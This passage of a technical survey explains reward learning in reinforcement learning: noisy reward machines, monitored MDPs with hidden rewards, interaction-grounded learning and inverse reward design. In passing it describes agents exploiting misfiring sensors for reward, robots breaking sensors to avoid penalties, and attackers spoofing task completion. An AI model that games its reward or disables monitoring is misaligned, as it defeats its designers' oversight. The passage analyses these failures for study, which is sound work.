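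The test conditions favoured the classifier, though. The robot received 78 numbers describing the positions of the gripper and the objects, rather than camera images. The training labels came from a handwritten function, so they contained no mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers could supply the labels in practice, but they did not test how the method copes with wrong ones. Vision-language models had trouble telling whether a window was fully open, so hacking is most likely to return through errors in the propositions. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that an attacker could craft inputs that make the agent believe it has completed a step. The formal rule makes clear how the propositions combine, but what they mean can still be ambiguous.

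### Learning the rule from outcomes

In Prob-IRM, the method that Parac and colleagues tested on the coffee-fetching robot, the agent is not given the rule, but at the end of each episode it knows for certain whether it succeeded, failed for good or ran out of time. It has to use these outcomes and unreliable sensor readings to find a reward machine that accounts for which sequences of events lead to success. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presented a first version for grid worlds, which stored its values in a table. The October 2026 version uses a neural network and also handles continuous movement.

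Each episode produces a *noisy trace*, which gives the probability of every proposition at every step. The learning system cannot use probabilities directly, so Prob-IRM turns each noisy trace into ten definite ones. For each definite trace, it draws "true" or "false" for every proposition at every step, using the probability in the noisy trace, then deletes empty steps and immediate repeats. For example, a successful episode might contain coffee with probability 0.9, later the office with probability 0.9, and nothing else of note. About eight of its ten definite traces will read "coffee, office" and about one will read "office" alone.

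*Inductive logic programming* then looks for a machine that fits these examples. It is a branch of machine learning that searches for a set of logical rules from which the examples follow. Here the rules describe the machine's states and transitions, and the machine ought to accept successful traces, reject failed ones and do neither with unfinished ones. Some of the examples are wrong, so the solver may leave an example unexplained at a price. It minimises

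length of the rules + total penalty of the unexplained examples.

The penalty for failing to explain a definite trace is larger when the trace appears often. Explaining the common "coffee, office" traces is therefore worth some extra length, while ignoring an occasional "office" trace caused by a missed detection adds only a small penalty.

Prob-IRM makes two corrections to the examples it learns from. The first reweights successes and failures, because an agent that moves at random fails more often than it succeeds, and without reweighting, the solver at first produced machines that captured only what to avoid. The second adds examples, because an agent that has become good at the task takes nearly the same route every time, so other valid routes become rare in the data and begin to look like noise. Prob-IRM generates these examples from its current machine by listing the paths to success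 and failure, along with partial versions of those paths. On a task with four coloured balls, the extra examples made learning substantially faster.

### When to replace the rule

Earlier methods replaced their machine as soon as a single trace contradicted it, for example when the agent succeeded but the machine had not reached its accepting state. With noisy sensors this test is unreliable, because a missed detection may have caused the contradiction, and a machine that fits every trace will also fit the sensor errors.

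Prob-IRM instead keeps a running average of its error. At the end of each episode, it records an error of −log p, where p is the probability its belief assigned to the actual outcome. When the average error since the last update exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 55%, the solver looks for a new machine. The new machine replaces the old one only if it scores better on the examples, and the policy then starts from scratch. Because of this score check, the exact threshold made little difference in the experiments.

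The policy never trains on the verdicts. On each step, its reward is the rise in the believed probability that the task is complete, minus the rise in the believed probability that it has failed. If the belief in success goes from 0.1 to 0.7, the agent receives 0.6, whether or not it has achieved anything. Extra shaping rewards favour machine states fewer transitions from success. An agent that found a spot where the office sensor misfires could therefore earn reward there. The mistake would show up as a growing average error against the verdicts, but the agent could respond only by learning a new machine over the same faulty propositions, which may not help.

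### Results under noise

Parac and colleagues varied sensor reliability from 100% down to 80%. In the main experiments, they made only the sensor for the first required event noisy, or both sensors when either of two events could come first. They compared Prob-IRM with an agent that had a correct handwritten machine, an earlier learner that treats every detection as correct, and a recurrent network that has memory but no machine.

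On the coffee task, and on a version in which the robot also collects the mail, Prob-IRM eventually performed as well as the handwritten machine at every noise level. It took longer because it had to learn the machine first. On the third task, visiting four locations in order, it still performed well at 90%, but its average performance fell at 80% because of one particularly difficult set of maps. The learner that treats every detection as correct did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. The recurrent network never solved any of the three office tasks reliably, even without noise.

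The pattern was similar in WaterWorld, where the agent is a ball that drifts among twelve moving balls and must touch certain colours in a given order. Prob-IRM solved all three tasks at every noise level. The recurrent network eventually learned the easier ones but made no progress on the sequence of four colours. The older learner failed on that sequence even with perfect sensors. Parac and colleagues attribute this to their own training set-up, which gives the solver all conflicting traces at once, and the solver ran out of time.

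Longer tasks are harder than these results suggest. With every sensor at 80%, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to do worse at four and mostly failed at five. If each required detection is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, every detection is right in 51% of successful three-step runs and 33% of successful five-step runs, before counting false alarms. The solver also takes longer as clean examples become scarce. It took less than 0.01% of the running time on the coffee task, but for four locations at 80% it took 27% on average and 75% in the worst run.

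A fixed cut-off is simpler than keeping probabilities, and it sometimes works. On the coffee task with sensors at 80%, a cut-off of 0.7 accepted every detection and gave good results, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection and the agent learned nothing.

In a more realistic test, the researchers replaced the artificial sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, ranged from 0.59 for decorations, which the robot must not touch, to 0.95 for the mail. Neither the handwritten machine nor Prob-IRM reached full performance. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handwritten machine, so starting with the right rule helped little when the detectors were poor.

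### Where a learned rule goes wrong

A short rule that explains the data need not be the rule the designer intended. Suppose a robot must bring coffee to an office, and the only way in leads past the coffee machine. Every successful trace then contains coffee, but reaching the office is enough to predict success, so the solver, which prefers shorter rules, will leave coffee out of the reward machine. This reward machine works in that building, but in one with a second door it would reward a robot that arrives without coffee. Parac and colleagues point out that noise can accidentally help, since a missed detection breaks the perfect correlation between getting coffee and reaching the office. A proper solution would add examples of traces that the reward machine accepts but the environment can't produce, or model which events cause which.

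Because its solver can ignore examples, Prob-IRM also loses a guarantee of the noise-free method it builds on, which provably finds a correct machine after finitely many updates. Prob-IRM can keep switching between incorrect machines, even with perfect sensors. Suppose a corridor has A at one end and B at the other, and reaching either counts as success. The solver minimises a total in which each transition in the machine adds 6 and each ignored example adds its penalty, with the penalties summing to 10. After one visit to each end, both examples carry a penalty of 5, so ignoring one adds less than including a second transition. The smaller of two penalties that sum to 10 can never exceed 5, so the solver never chooses the machine that accepts both ends. As the visits accumulate, it switches between "A only" and "B only". Each switch needs more new evidence than the last, about 500 million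 episodes by the hundredth, so in practice the machine would settle, but on only half of the rule.

Besides the verdicts, Prob-IRM must be given the list of propositions, the sensors' error rates and how often each proposition occurs. Rewards must be 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. The verdicts are the strongest requirement. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide them, which is reasonable for coffee deliveries but much less so for tasks whose success is hard to judge.

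### When the rewards themselves are noisy

Prob-IRM handles unreliable events and reliable outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which events are reliable but rewards fluctuate. In its example, a miner must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and carry it to market while avoiding traps. Delivering gold earns about 1 and delivering platinum about 1.1, but the exact amounts depend on the ore's purity and the day's prices.

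This is enough to make a learner that assumes exact rewards fail. The same sequence of events can earn a reward of 0.95 one time and 1 another, and no ordinary reward machine can produce both. Even when no sequence receives two different rewards, the learner keeps adding states to explain random differences. A *stochastic reward machine* gives each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Two such machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same best policy, so the agent only needs to get the averages right.

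The learning algorithm assumes a known bound on the noise, such as the tolerance printed on a measuring device. A trace contradicts the current machine if any reward in it differs from the expected value by more than this bound. The algorithm first tries to repair the machine by shifting its expected values. If that fails, it passes all the contradicting traces to a constraint solver, which returns the smallest machine that fits them. The algorithm then re-estimates that machine's expected values from everything the agent has observed.

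With enough exploration, this process converges to a machine with the right expected rewards and to an optimal policy. The proof also requires that noise not hide a real difference in average reward. This condition would fail if one transition gave rewards between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gave rewards between 0 and 1. Their averages could be 0.15 and 0.5, but the algorithm could not tell them apart because both ranges fit within the same noise bound.

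In the mining task, the new algorithm learned an optimal policy faster than a simpler one that replayed each contradicting trajectory 20 times and averaged the results. The noise-free learner kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. In a farming task, where outcomes vary so much that trajectories seldom recur, the averaging method stalled waiting for five repeats of a trajectory. All three did equally well on versions without noise.

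Corazza and colleagues assume that the labels, the noise bound and the average reward are correct. The assumption about the average reward limits the method to random errors. If a faulty scale overvalued every delivery of gold by 0.2, the algorithm would still converge smoothly, but to a machine in which gold is worth more than platinum.

### Inferring the rule from behaviour

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows that a learner who sees no rewards or verdicts can infer the structure of a reward machine from an expert's behaviour. The learner looks for places where the expert acts differently in the same situation. For example, a guard who patrols rooms A, B, C and D in order will leave room B in one direction after visiting A for the first time, and perhaps in another direction later in the round. If the expert's action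 probabilities in the same cell differ between two histories of events, those histories must have led to different machine states.

The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine that separates the histories in every pair. It then applies a standard method to find reward numbers under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Shehab and colleagues prove that the histories don't need to be longer than the number of environment states times the square of the largest allowed number of machine states. With histories of that length, the algorithm finds a machine that makes the same behaviour optimal in that environment as the true machine does. For the patrol task, with 16 cells and four machine states, the bound is 256 events, but six were enough in practice to recover the true machine, apart from the names of its states.

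In another of their examples, a robot must stack blocks in configuration a and then b without passing through a forbidden configuration d. If it obeys, it earns 1 on every step forever. If it passes through d, it gets 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it moves at random. An observer who sees only the actions therefore cannot tell whether the robot is earning 1 on every step or nothing, which is a special case of a general ambiguity in rewards inferred from behaviour. With up to four machine states allowed, the solver found more than 1,000 structures that fitted the data. With a limit of three it found just one, not counting relabelled copies, but that machine is smaller than the true one.

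The method doesn't need rewards, but it relies on strong assumptions. The event labels, the model of the environment and the limit on machine states must all be correct. The expert must be optimal under an objective that includes a bonus for varied actions. The theory also assumes that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities after every history, which would take unlimited demonstrations. Shehab and colleagues leave the case of finite demonstrations to future work.

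Labels are not always available either. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, a 2024 paper by Baert, Leroux and Simoens, presents a method that learns both the important events and the reward machine from raw recordings of robots at work, without a list of propositions. The demonstrations are then the only source of information about the task. If every demonstrator pauses above the table before grasping a block, nothing in the recordings distinguishes the pause, which is a habit, from the grasp, which is part of the task.

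### Machines without labels, and machines written by language models

*Symbolic reward machines* do not need a separate labelling function, because their transitions carry conditions on the environment's own variables, such as "battery below 20%" or "less than one metre from the depot". Somebody still has to choose the right variables and thresholds, or an algorithm has to learn them from rewards or demonstrations assumed to be correct. A wrong reading from the battery gauge also has the same effect as a wrong label.

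A person who can describe a task in English may not want to write any kind of machine, so Li and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer o3, write the machines instead. The prompt described GeoGrid, listed the five propositions with their meanings, and gave a task in English. Neither model was specially trained for this or had any experience of the environment. Each model tried each of the four grid tasks five times, and the researchers checked the resulting machines by hand.

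The o3 model produced a correct machine every time. GPT-4o did so on three of the tasks, but on the task with all six objects, each of its five attempts had one wrong transition. The researchers' own machine for that task has 10 states and 18 transitions. An agent would train on a faulty machine as readily as on a correct one, so the machines had to be checked by hand, which becomes harder as they grow.

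The English in the prompts was also unusually exact. It specified when an episode ends, what happens if the agent breaks a rule and when the agent earns the reward. Everyday requests leave such details out, and even careful writers make mistakes. The task with forbidden triangles runs from red to blue to green in the list of test tasks, but from red to green to blue in the prompt for the language models. A translator that made no errors would turn these two descriptions into two different machines.

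## Learning when the reward is hidden some or all of the time

Prob-IRM needs a verdict at the end of every episode, so a person who supplies the verdicts has to be there every time. A household robot will often work alone. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in parts of the home. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, even though the spill is just as bad. The robot should not treat the missing penalty as a reward of zero, or learn to avoid or break the sensors to escape bad feedback.

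### The environment and the monitor

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual set-up of states, actions and rewards. A *monitored* MDP, or Mon-MDP, combines two MDPs. The environment has state sᴱ, action aᴱ and reward rᴱ, and the monitor has state sᴹ, action aᴹ and reward rᴹ. For example, the monitor's state could be whether a camera is on, its action could be flipping the switch, and its reward could be a penalty for running the camera. The environment can also affect the monitor, since a robot may have to reach the switch before flipping it.

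On each step, the agent sees both states, chooses both actions and receives rᴹ. Instead of rᴱ, it observes the output of a *monitor function*, which depends on rᴱ, sᴹ and aᴹ. This output is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "no reward observed". The agent's objective is to maximise the expected discounted sum of

rᴱ + rᴹ,

whether or not it ever observes rᴱ. The monitor therefore affects what the agent knows about its behaviour, but not how good that behaviour is. The main theoretical results assume a *truthful* monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. Rewards that are shown but false are a separate problem.

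### Why optimism fails

Many algorithms explore by optimism. The agent starts with a high reward estimate for every option it has not tried and always picks the option with the highest estimate. Either the reward turns out to be as good as expected, or the estimate falls and the agent tries something else.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails in a simple corridor. The leftmost cell holds a small coin and the rightmost a large one, and the agent starts one step from the small coin. A button turns on monitoring, which lets the agent see what the coins are worth but reduces its reward by 1 per step. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy is to walk right and take the large coin without touching the button.

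A purely optimistic agent never discovers this. Its estimates for the two coins are equally high, so it takes the closer one, on the left. It can't see the reward, so its estimate for that coin stays high and it goes left again in the next episode. Pressing the button would reveal the reward, but it carries a known penalty and, by the agent's estimates, brings no gain. *Posterior sampling*, where the agent picks a plausible model of the environment at random and acts as if it were true, can fail for the same reason. Pressing the button is never part of the best plan, whatever the coins are worth, so no sampled model leads the agent to press it.

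The paper solves this by making exploration independent of the value estimates. At step t, the agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often and divides log t by N, the number of times it has tried that combination. If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for that combination. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated return. At step 1,000, the result is about 3.5 for a combination tried twice and about 0.14 for one tried 50 times. The combinations include pressing the button and taking each coin with monitoring on, so the agent eventually sees both rewards. As the counts grow, it explores less. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can keep returning to every combination and every environment reward is visible under some condition.

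### Rewards that never appear

That last condition fails if no sensor covers the garage. A Mon-MDP is *solvable* if at least one policy is optimal under every reward function the agent can never rule out, and *unsolvable* otherwise. In the extreme, *hopeless* case, every policy is optimal under some reward function the agent can never rule out, for example when the agent never sees any environment reward.

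In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) aim, in unsolvable cases, for the policy that would be best if every reward that can never be observed had its lowest possible value. Suppose one door leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to something the agent can never see. The agent should treat the third door as if it led to a snake, even though it may lead to treasure.

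A reward the agent has not seen yet may be impossible to see or merely rare. An agent that is pessimistic from the start may never try to observe it, while one that stays optimistic will keep trying forever, even when the reward can't be seen. The paper's algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore switches between two kinds of episode. In *optimise* episodes, the agent plans with a learned model of the environment and the monitor. It assigns the lowest possible value to any environment reward it has never observed. For the others, it uses the observed average plus a bonus that shrinks with experience.

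In *observe* episodes, the agent ignores the task and looks for rewards it has never seen. It receives credit for trying a combination according to how likely the reward there could still be to appear. After n failed attempts, the upper estimate of that probability is

1 − e^(−β/n),

where β is a constant. With β = 3, for example, the estimate falls from 0.95 after one attempt to 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total, so the agent spent more and more of its time on the task.

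Kazemipour and colleagues also prove a limit on how many steps the agent can spend doing noticeably worse than the pessimistic target. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward, so it becomes 20 times as large if that probability falls from 1 to 1/20. They show in a simpler setting that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

One of the test grids contained a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several cells that were also worth −10 but whose rewards never appeared. Monitoring carried a penalty of 0.2 per step, and a button switched it on and off. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to reach the chest while avoiding the snake and the unobservable cells, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. With that monitor's workings supplied in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps on average. The earlier directed-exploration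 method kept visiting the unobservable cells because nothing corrected its random initial estimates of their rewards. According to a footnote in the paper, starting with pessimistic estimates would eventually fix this. On 48 benchmarks from earlier work, Monitored MBIE-EB did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

Pessimism was the right guess in the treasure grid because the hidden rewards were as bad as possible. If they had been good, the agent would have missed them. The method also requires knowing the lowest possible reward and counting visits to individual states, which is impractical in large environments.

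### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

An agent may not need pessimism if an unmonitored room looks just like a monitored one. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for a wet one and −0.2 for the floor. The environment has more than 10¹⁸ states, too many for a table, so a neural network learned to predict rewards from those the robot observed. The policy then trained on these predictions.

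In the first test, the robot could ask for monitoring at a penalty of 0.2 per step. With the reward model, it quickly learned to water the plants without asking. A version that recorded missing rewards as zero kept asking all the time. A version that discarded every step without an observed reward asked whenever it watered a plant, because it had learned only from monitored watering.

In the second test, monitoring covered only the left half of the room. This case is formally unsolvable, because the robot's observations cannot rule out that watering plants on the right is bad. The robot nevertheless performed almost equally well in both halves. The reward model predicted similar rewards for similar-looking plants, which happened to be correct.

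The same assumption failed when the researchers added four cacti to the unmonitored half, with a penalty of 1 for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though its input represented the two kinds of plant differently. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this *overgeneralisation*.

To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. At each update, the algorithm drew ten of them and improved the policy's average result under the k models that gave it the worst results. The robot could now observe what happened when it watered ordinary plants and cacti, but the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar plants. With a single reward model, it watered one unfamiliar type an estimated 4.0 times per episode, though this figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.8 to 8.0), compared with 3.3 times for ordinary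 plants in the monitored half. Using the worst five of the ten models cut watering of that type by about 80%, and using only the worst one made little further difference. Watering of ordinary plants rose by 16% to 30%.

This kind of caution depends on the models disagreeing. If all 500 models made the same mistake about cacti, even the worst of the ten would give no warning. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) add a formal definition of overgeneralisation in the version published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. They say that success largely depends on how the input represents the state, how well the network generalises and how regular the rewards are.

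### Learning what a reaction means

In *interaction-grounded learning*, the learner never observes the reward, only a reaction that carries information about it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smart speaker that has to learn how its owner expresses pleasure and annoyance. In each round, the learner sees a context x, such as a spoken request, and chooses one of K actions. It then receives feedback y, such as a sound, a gesture or a brain signal. The hidden reward r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Rounds are independent, so an action has no effect on later requests.

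The problem cannot be solved without further assumptions. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, consider a task in which the context and action determine the reward, and the feedback only repeats the context and action. Someone who knew the rule for the reward could always work it out from the feedback. But the learner gets no new information from the feedback, so the data fit any rule about which actions succeed. An algorithm that succeeds in one environment will therefore fail in another that produces identical data.

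The 2021 paper rules this out by assuming *conditional independence*, meaning that once the reward is fixed, the feedback does not depend on the context or the action. The speaker's owner might make several sounds when pleased, but how often they make each one must not depend on the request or on what the speaker did.

Even then, the learner can confuse success with failure. Suppose the speaker can only turn on a light or play music. One third of requests are for light, one third for music and one third for something it can't do. The speaker responds at random, and the owner hums when the response matches the request and clicks their tongue otherwise. The data fit the interpretation that humming means success. They fit equally well if the owner clicks when pleased, wants music after saying "light" and light after saying "music", and is happy with either response to the third kind of request.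 Both interpretations satisfy conditional independence.

The learner can break this symmetry if it knows that random responses usually fail. Humming follows one third of the random responses and clicking follows two thirds, so humming must mean success. Without the third kind of request, both sounds would be equally common, and the learner could not use their frequency to tell which one means success.

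The 2021 algorithm uses the same clue less directly. It looks for a *decoder* ψ, which gives each piece of feedback a score between 0 and 1, together with a policy π whose scores exceed those of a random policy by as much as possible. Under conditional independence, this difference equals

(V(π) − V(random)) × Δψ,

where V is the true success rate and Δψ is the decoder's average score after a success minus its average score after a failure. The product can also be positive when both factors are negative, that is, when a reversed decoder is paired with a bad policy. If exactly one of ten actions is right each time, the correct interpretation reaches 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while the reversed one reaches only (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. In the speaker example, both reach 1/3, so the algorithm can't choose between them. The paper notes that with two actions, a random policy is never bad enough for this method.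 The 2022 method can handle the example because it checks directly, for each action, whether the decoded success rate under random behaviour is below one half, and reverses the decoder if it is not.

In the main 2021 experiment, the context was a picture of a handwritten digit, and the learner had to name the digit. The feedback was a picture of a one if the answer was right and a zero if it was wrong. After 60,000 examples, the learner reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a learner that saw the rewards and 90.6% for one trained on the correct answers.

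Sorting the feedback pictures into groups is not enough in general, although it would have worked here. Suppose success produces a picture of a three, and failure produces any other digit with equal probability. Under random guessing, all ten digits appear equally often, as they would if success produced a seven, so the learner can't tell from the groups alone which digit means success. It has to use how the feedback varies with its contexts and actions.

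### Feedback that depends on the action or the person

Conditional independence is often unrealistic. If a computer displays its guess of the number a person is imagining, the person's brain signals will reflect the number on the screen as well as whether the guess is right. The 2022 method allows for this by learning, for each action, one score from the context and one from the feedback, trained to match on real pairs but not on shuffled ones. Once the action is fixed, only the reward links context and feedback, so a match reveals the reward, apart from the possible reversal.

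In a simulation of this task with three numbers, the 2022 method reached an accuracy of 89% with 1% noise and 64% with 10% noise, while the original stayed at about 33%, the level of chance. On 271 classification datasets, with feedback consisting of the action and the reward, the 2022 method averaged 35.7%, compared with 58.0% for a learner that received the reward explicitly. The original averaged 15.7%, worse than giving the same answer every time (25.3%). On a subset of 83 larger datasets, the 2022 method averaged 50.1%, much closer to the 58.4% for the learner with explicit rewards.

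Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, address noisy feedback instead. They train the decoder so that the feedback carries as little information as possible about the context and action once the decoded reward is known. They report that this works better than the original method when feedback is noisy.

People also differ in how they react to the same outcome. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) lets the feedback depend on the context, which can include who the user is. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to tasks with several steps, where the user reacts only once, at the end.

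Their method tries final actions at random and learns to predict from the reaction which action came before it. In their simulated task, one of five actions succeeds 90% of the time in the favourable final state, and the other four each succeed 10% of the time. After a success, the probability that the agent chose the good action is 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69. After a failure, it is 0.1/3.7, or about 0.03, and each of the other actions has a probability of about 0.24. A reaction that points strongly to one action therefore indicates success, whatever form it takes for that user. The decoder assigns full reward only when the predicted probability of the action taken reaches 0.69, so it misses successes by the other four actions and underestimates their value, but it is correct for the best one.

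This reasoning holds only if most actions fail. It also doesn't hold in states where every action is equally good, because the reaction then gives no information about the action. The designer must supply the expected reward for such states, for example zero when a chatbot can only reply "I don't know".

In the simulated task, the feedback equalled the reward in 70% of episodes and was reversed in the other 30%, and the context showed which kind each episode was. After 40,000 episodes, the average true reward was close to 0.7, out of a best possible 0.729. For a second test, the researchers built two-turn dialogues from about 3,700 samples of restaurant and cinema bookings and used a language model to write the wrong options. The average reward in this test reached 0.95 out of 1.

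Zhang and colleagues prove that, for large T, the total shortfall from the best policy over T episodes grows no faster than about T^(3/4). At that rate, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with eight times under the earlier guarantee for single-step tasks. The proof assumes that the reaction depends only on the context, the final state and whether the outcome was a success. This assumption could fail if a user got the right booking but sounded annoyed because the chatbot had asked too many questions.

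## Treating the written reward as evidence of what was meant

An agent can treat a handwritten reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, much as the smart speaker in the previous section had to interpret its owner's reactions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects only dirt paths and grass lawns, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment, the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered, and it may drive straight in if it takes her reward literally.

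Alice tested her reward only on maps without lava. Adding a heavy penalty for lava would not have changed the behaviour on those maps, so the missing penalty is not evidence that she considers lava harmless.

### From the proxy to a range of possible rewards

*Inverse reward design* assumes that designers tend to pick proxies that lead to good behaviour, judged by the true reward, in the training environment. Suppose that rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of dirt and grass cells on a route. Let w be the true weights and w̃ the weights Alice wrote. Let φ(w̃) be the average feature totals when the robot plans with w̃ on the training map. The probability that she writes w̃ is then

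P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w).

The product w·φ(w̃) is the true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing proxies. The normalising term Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy she could have written. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible true reward, given what she wrote, is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w).

For example, suppose the robot can reach the target on the training map over four cells of dirt or two cells of grass. There are four candidate rewards, all equally likely beforehand, and Alice writes one of them. Reaching the target is worth the same under each, and β is 1.

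| Candidate | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Route in training | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | −1 | −3 | 0 | Dirt | 0.30 |
| Lava is dangerous | −1 | −3 | −10 | Dirt | 0.30 |
| Lava is valuable | −1 | −3 | +10 | Dirt | 0.30 |
| Grass is fine | −1 | −1 | 0 | Grass | 0.09 |

If "as written" is the true reward, the dirt route returns −4 and the grass route −6. Three of the four proxies lead to the dirt route, so the probability that Alice writes this particular proxy is e⁻⁴/(3e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.32. The two candidates with a different value for lava also give 0.32, because lava plays no part in training. "Grass is fine" gives about 0.10. Dividing each probability by their sum gives the last column.

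Alice's choice is therefore good evidence about grass but none about lava. A higher β would make "grass is fine" even less likely, but the other three hypotheses would remain equally probable. More tests on the same map would not separate them either, which is an identifiability problem.

With four candidates, Z(w) has only four terms, but real weights can take infinitely many values. Each term requires solving a planning problem to find what the robot would do with that proxy, and the sum has to be recalculated for every candidate w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One estimates the sum from a random sample of proxies. The other replaces it with a sum over possible routes, which amounts to treating the robot's training route as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. Standard *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from demonstrations, can then be used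 to infer w.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A robot that knows the probabilities may still enter the lava. Suppose the new map offers a detour over four cells of dirt or a shortcut through one cell of lava. The average reward for lava across the four candidates is zero, while the detour returns −4, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. *Risk-averse* planning instead compares the worst cases, which are −4 for the detour and −10 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the detour. In practice, the robot samples rewards from the posterior (the probabilities after Bayes' rule) and plans for the worst reward in the sample.

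The robot can pick one worst reward for the whole route or a different one at each step. Picking at each step is more cautious, and it worked better in the experiments. Each sampled reward then needs to penalize only one type of dangerous terrain, rather than all of them at once.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designer measures all features relative to one option, that option scores zero under every candidate reward. The robot then chooses it unless another option is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the average features of the training behaviour to zero. If the starting state is the zero point instead, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure.

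The original tests used small grids called Lavaland. In one, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain during training, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other gave the reading for the target. A robot that took the written reward literally could go to the lava, while a robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, lava covered 5% of the test map, and the robots received 50 numbers for each cell, with no lava indicator. The robot using inverse reward design avoided lava far better than the literal one when the reward was a linear function of those numbers. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted the cells into known terrains, because it could mistake lava for the target.

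The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, just as pessimism about hidden rewards can make an agent miss treasure. The method also needs at least one of its candidate rewards to be close to the true reward. Its model of Alice allows for random errors in choosing a proxy but not for a consistent bias.

### Asking the designer for more evidence

The robot could also ask about what it doesn't know. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that books flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight on the training list, a $7 non-stop. Penalties for price and layovers are enough for that, so she doesn't notice that she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, and the program later books one.

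The finished reward reveals only which training flight Alice likes best. In the active method, she instead compares a few rewards at a time and picks the one that leads to the best choice. In one pair, both rewards ignore layovers, but one leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best on the list, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight. If there are ten candidate rewards and Alice never makes a mistake, picking the single best one has ten possible outcomes. Comparing them in pairs can reveal which of about 3.6 million possible rankings is hers.

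The program picks the question that should reveal the most about the true reward. In simulations, after as few as five questions, even small questions chosen at random led to better behaviour in new environments than full inverse reward design did. Picking the questions expected to be most informative improved behaviour further. But the answers came from simulated designers, and real designers may find some comparisons hard.

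This does not solve the lava problem, because comparisons on a lava-free map cannot show what Alice thinks of lava. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) moves the questions to deployment. The robot collects the environments it encounters, asks about each batch and plans cautiously in the meantime. Liampas reports that the robot adapted quickly to new features. The drawback is that a person has to answer every question separately for each environment in the batch.

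Designers often find that a change which fixes the reward in one environment breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let them write a separate reward for each environment and combine the evidence:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ),

where Mᵢ is the environment for which the designer wrote w̃ᵢ. In studies with 30 people on a grid task and 60 on a simulated robot arm, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all environments. It also reduced *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable true return, by 69.8% in new environments. In a follow-up with five types of terrain, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of them, and it disappeared when each contained two or all five.

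The participants saw the ideal route and only had to find weights that reproduced it. The studies therefore show that separate rewards are easier to tune, but not that they help designers who have forgotten something.

### Acting beside someone who knows the goal

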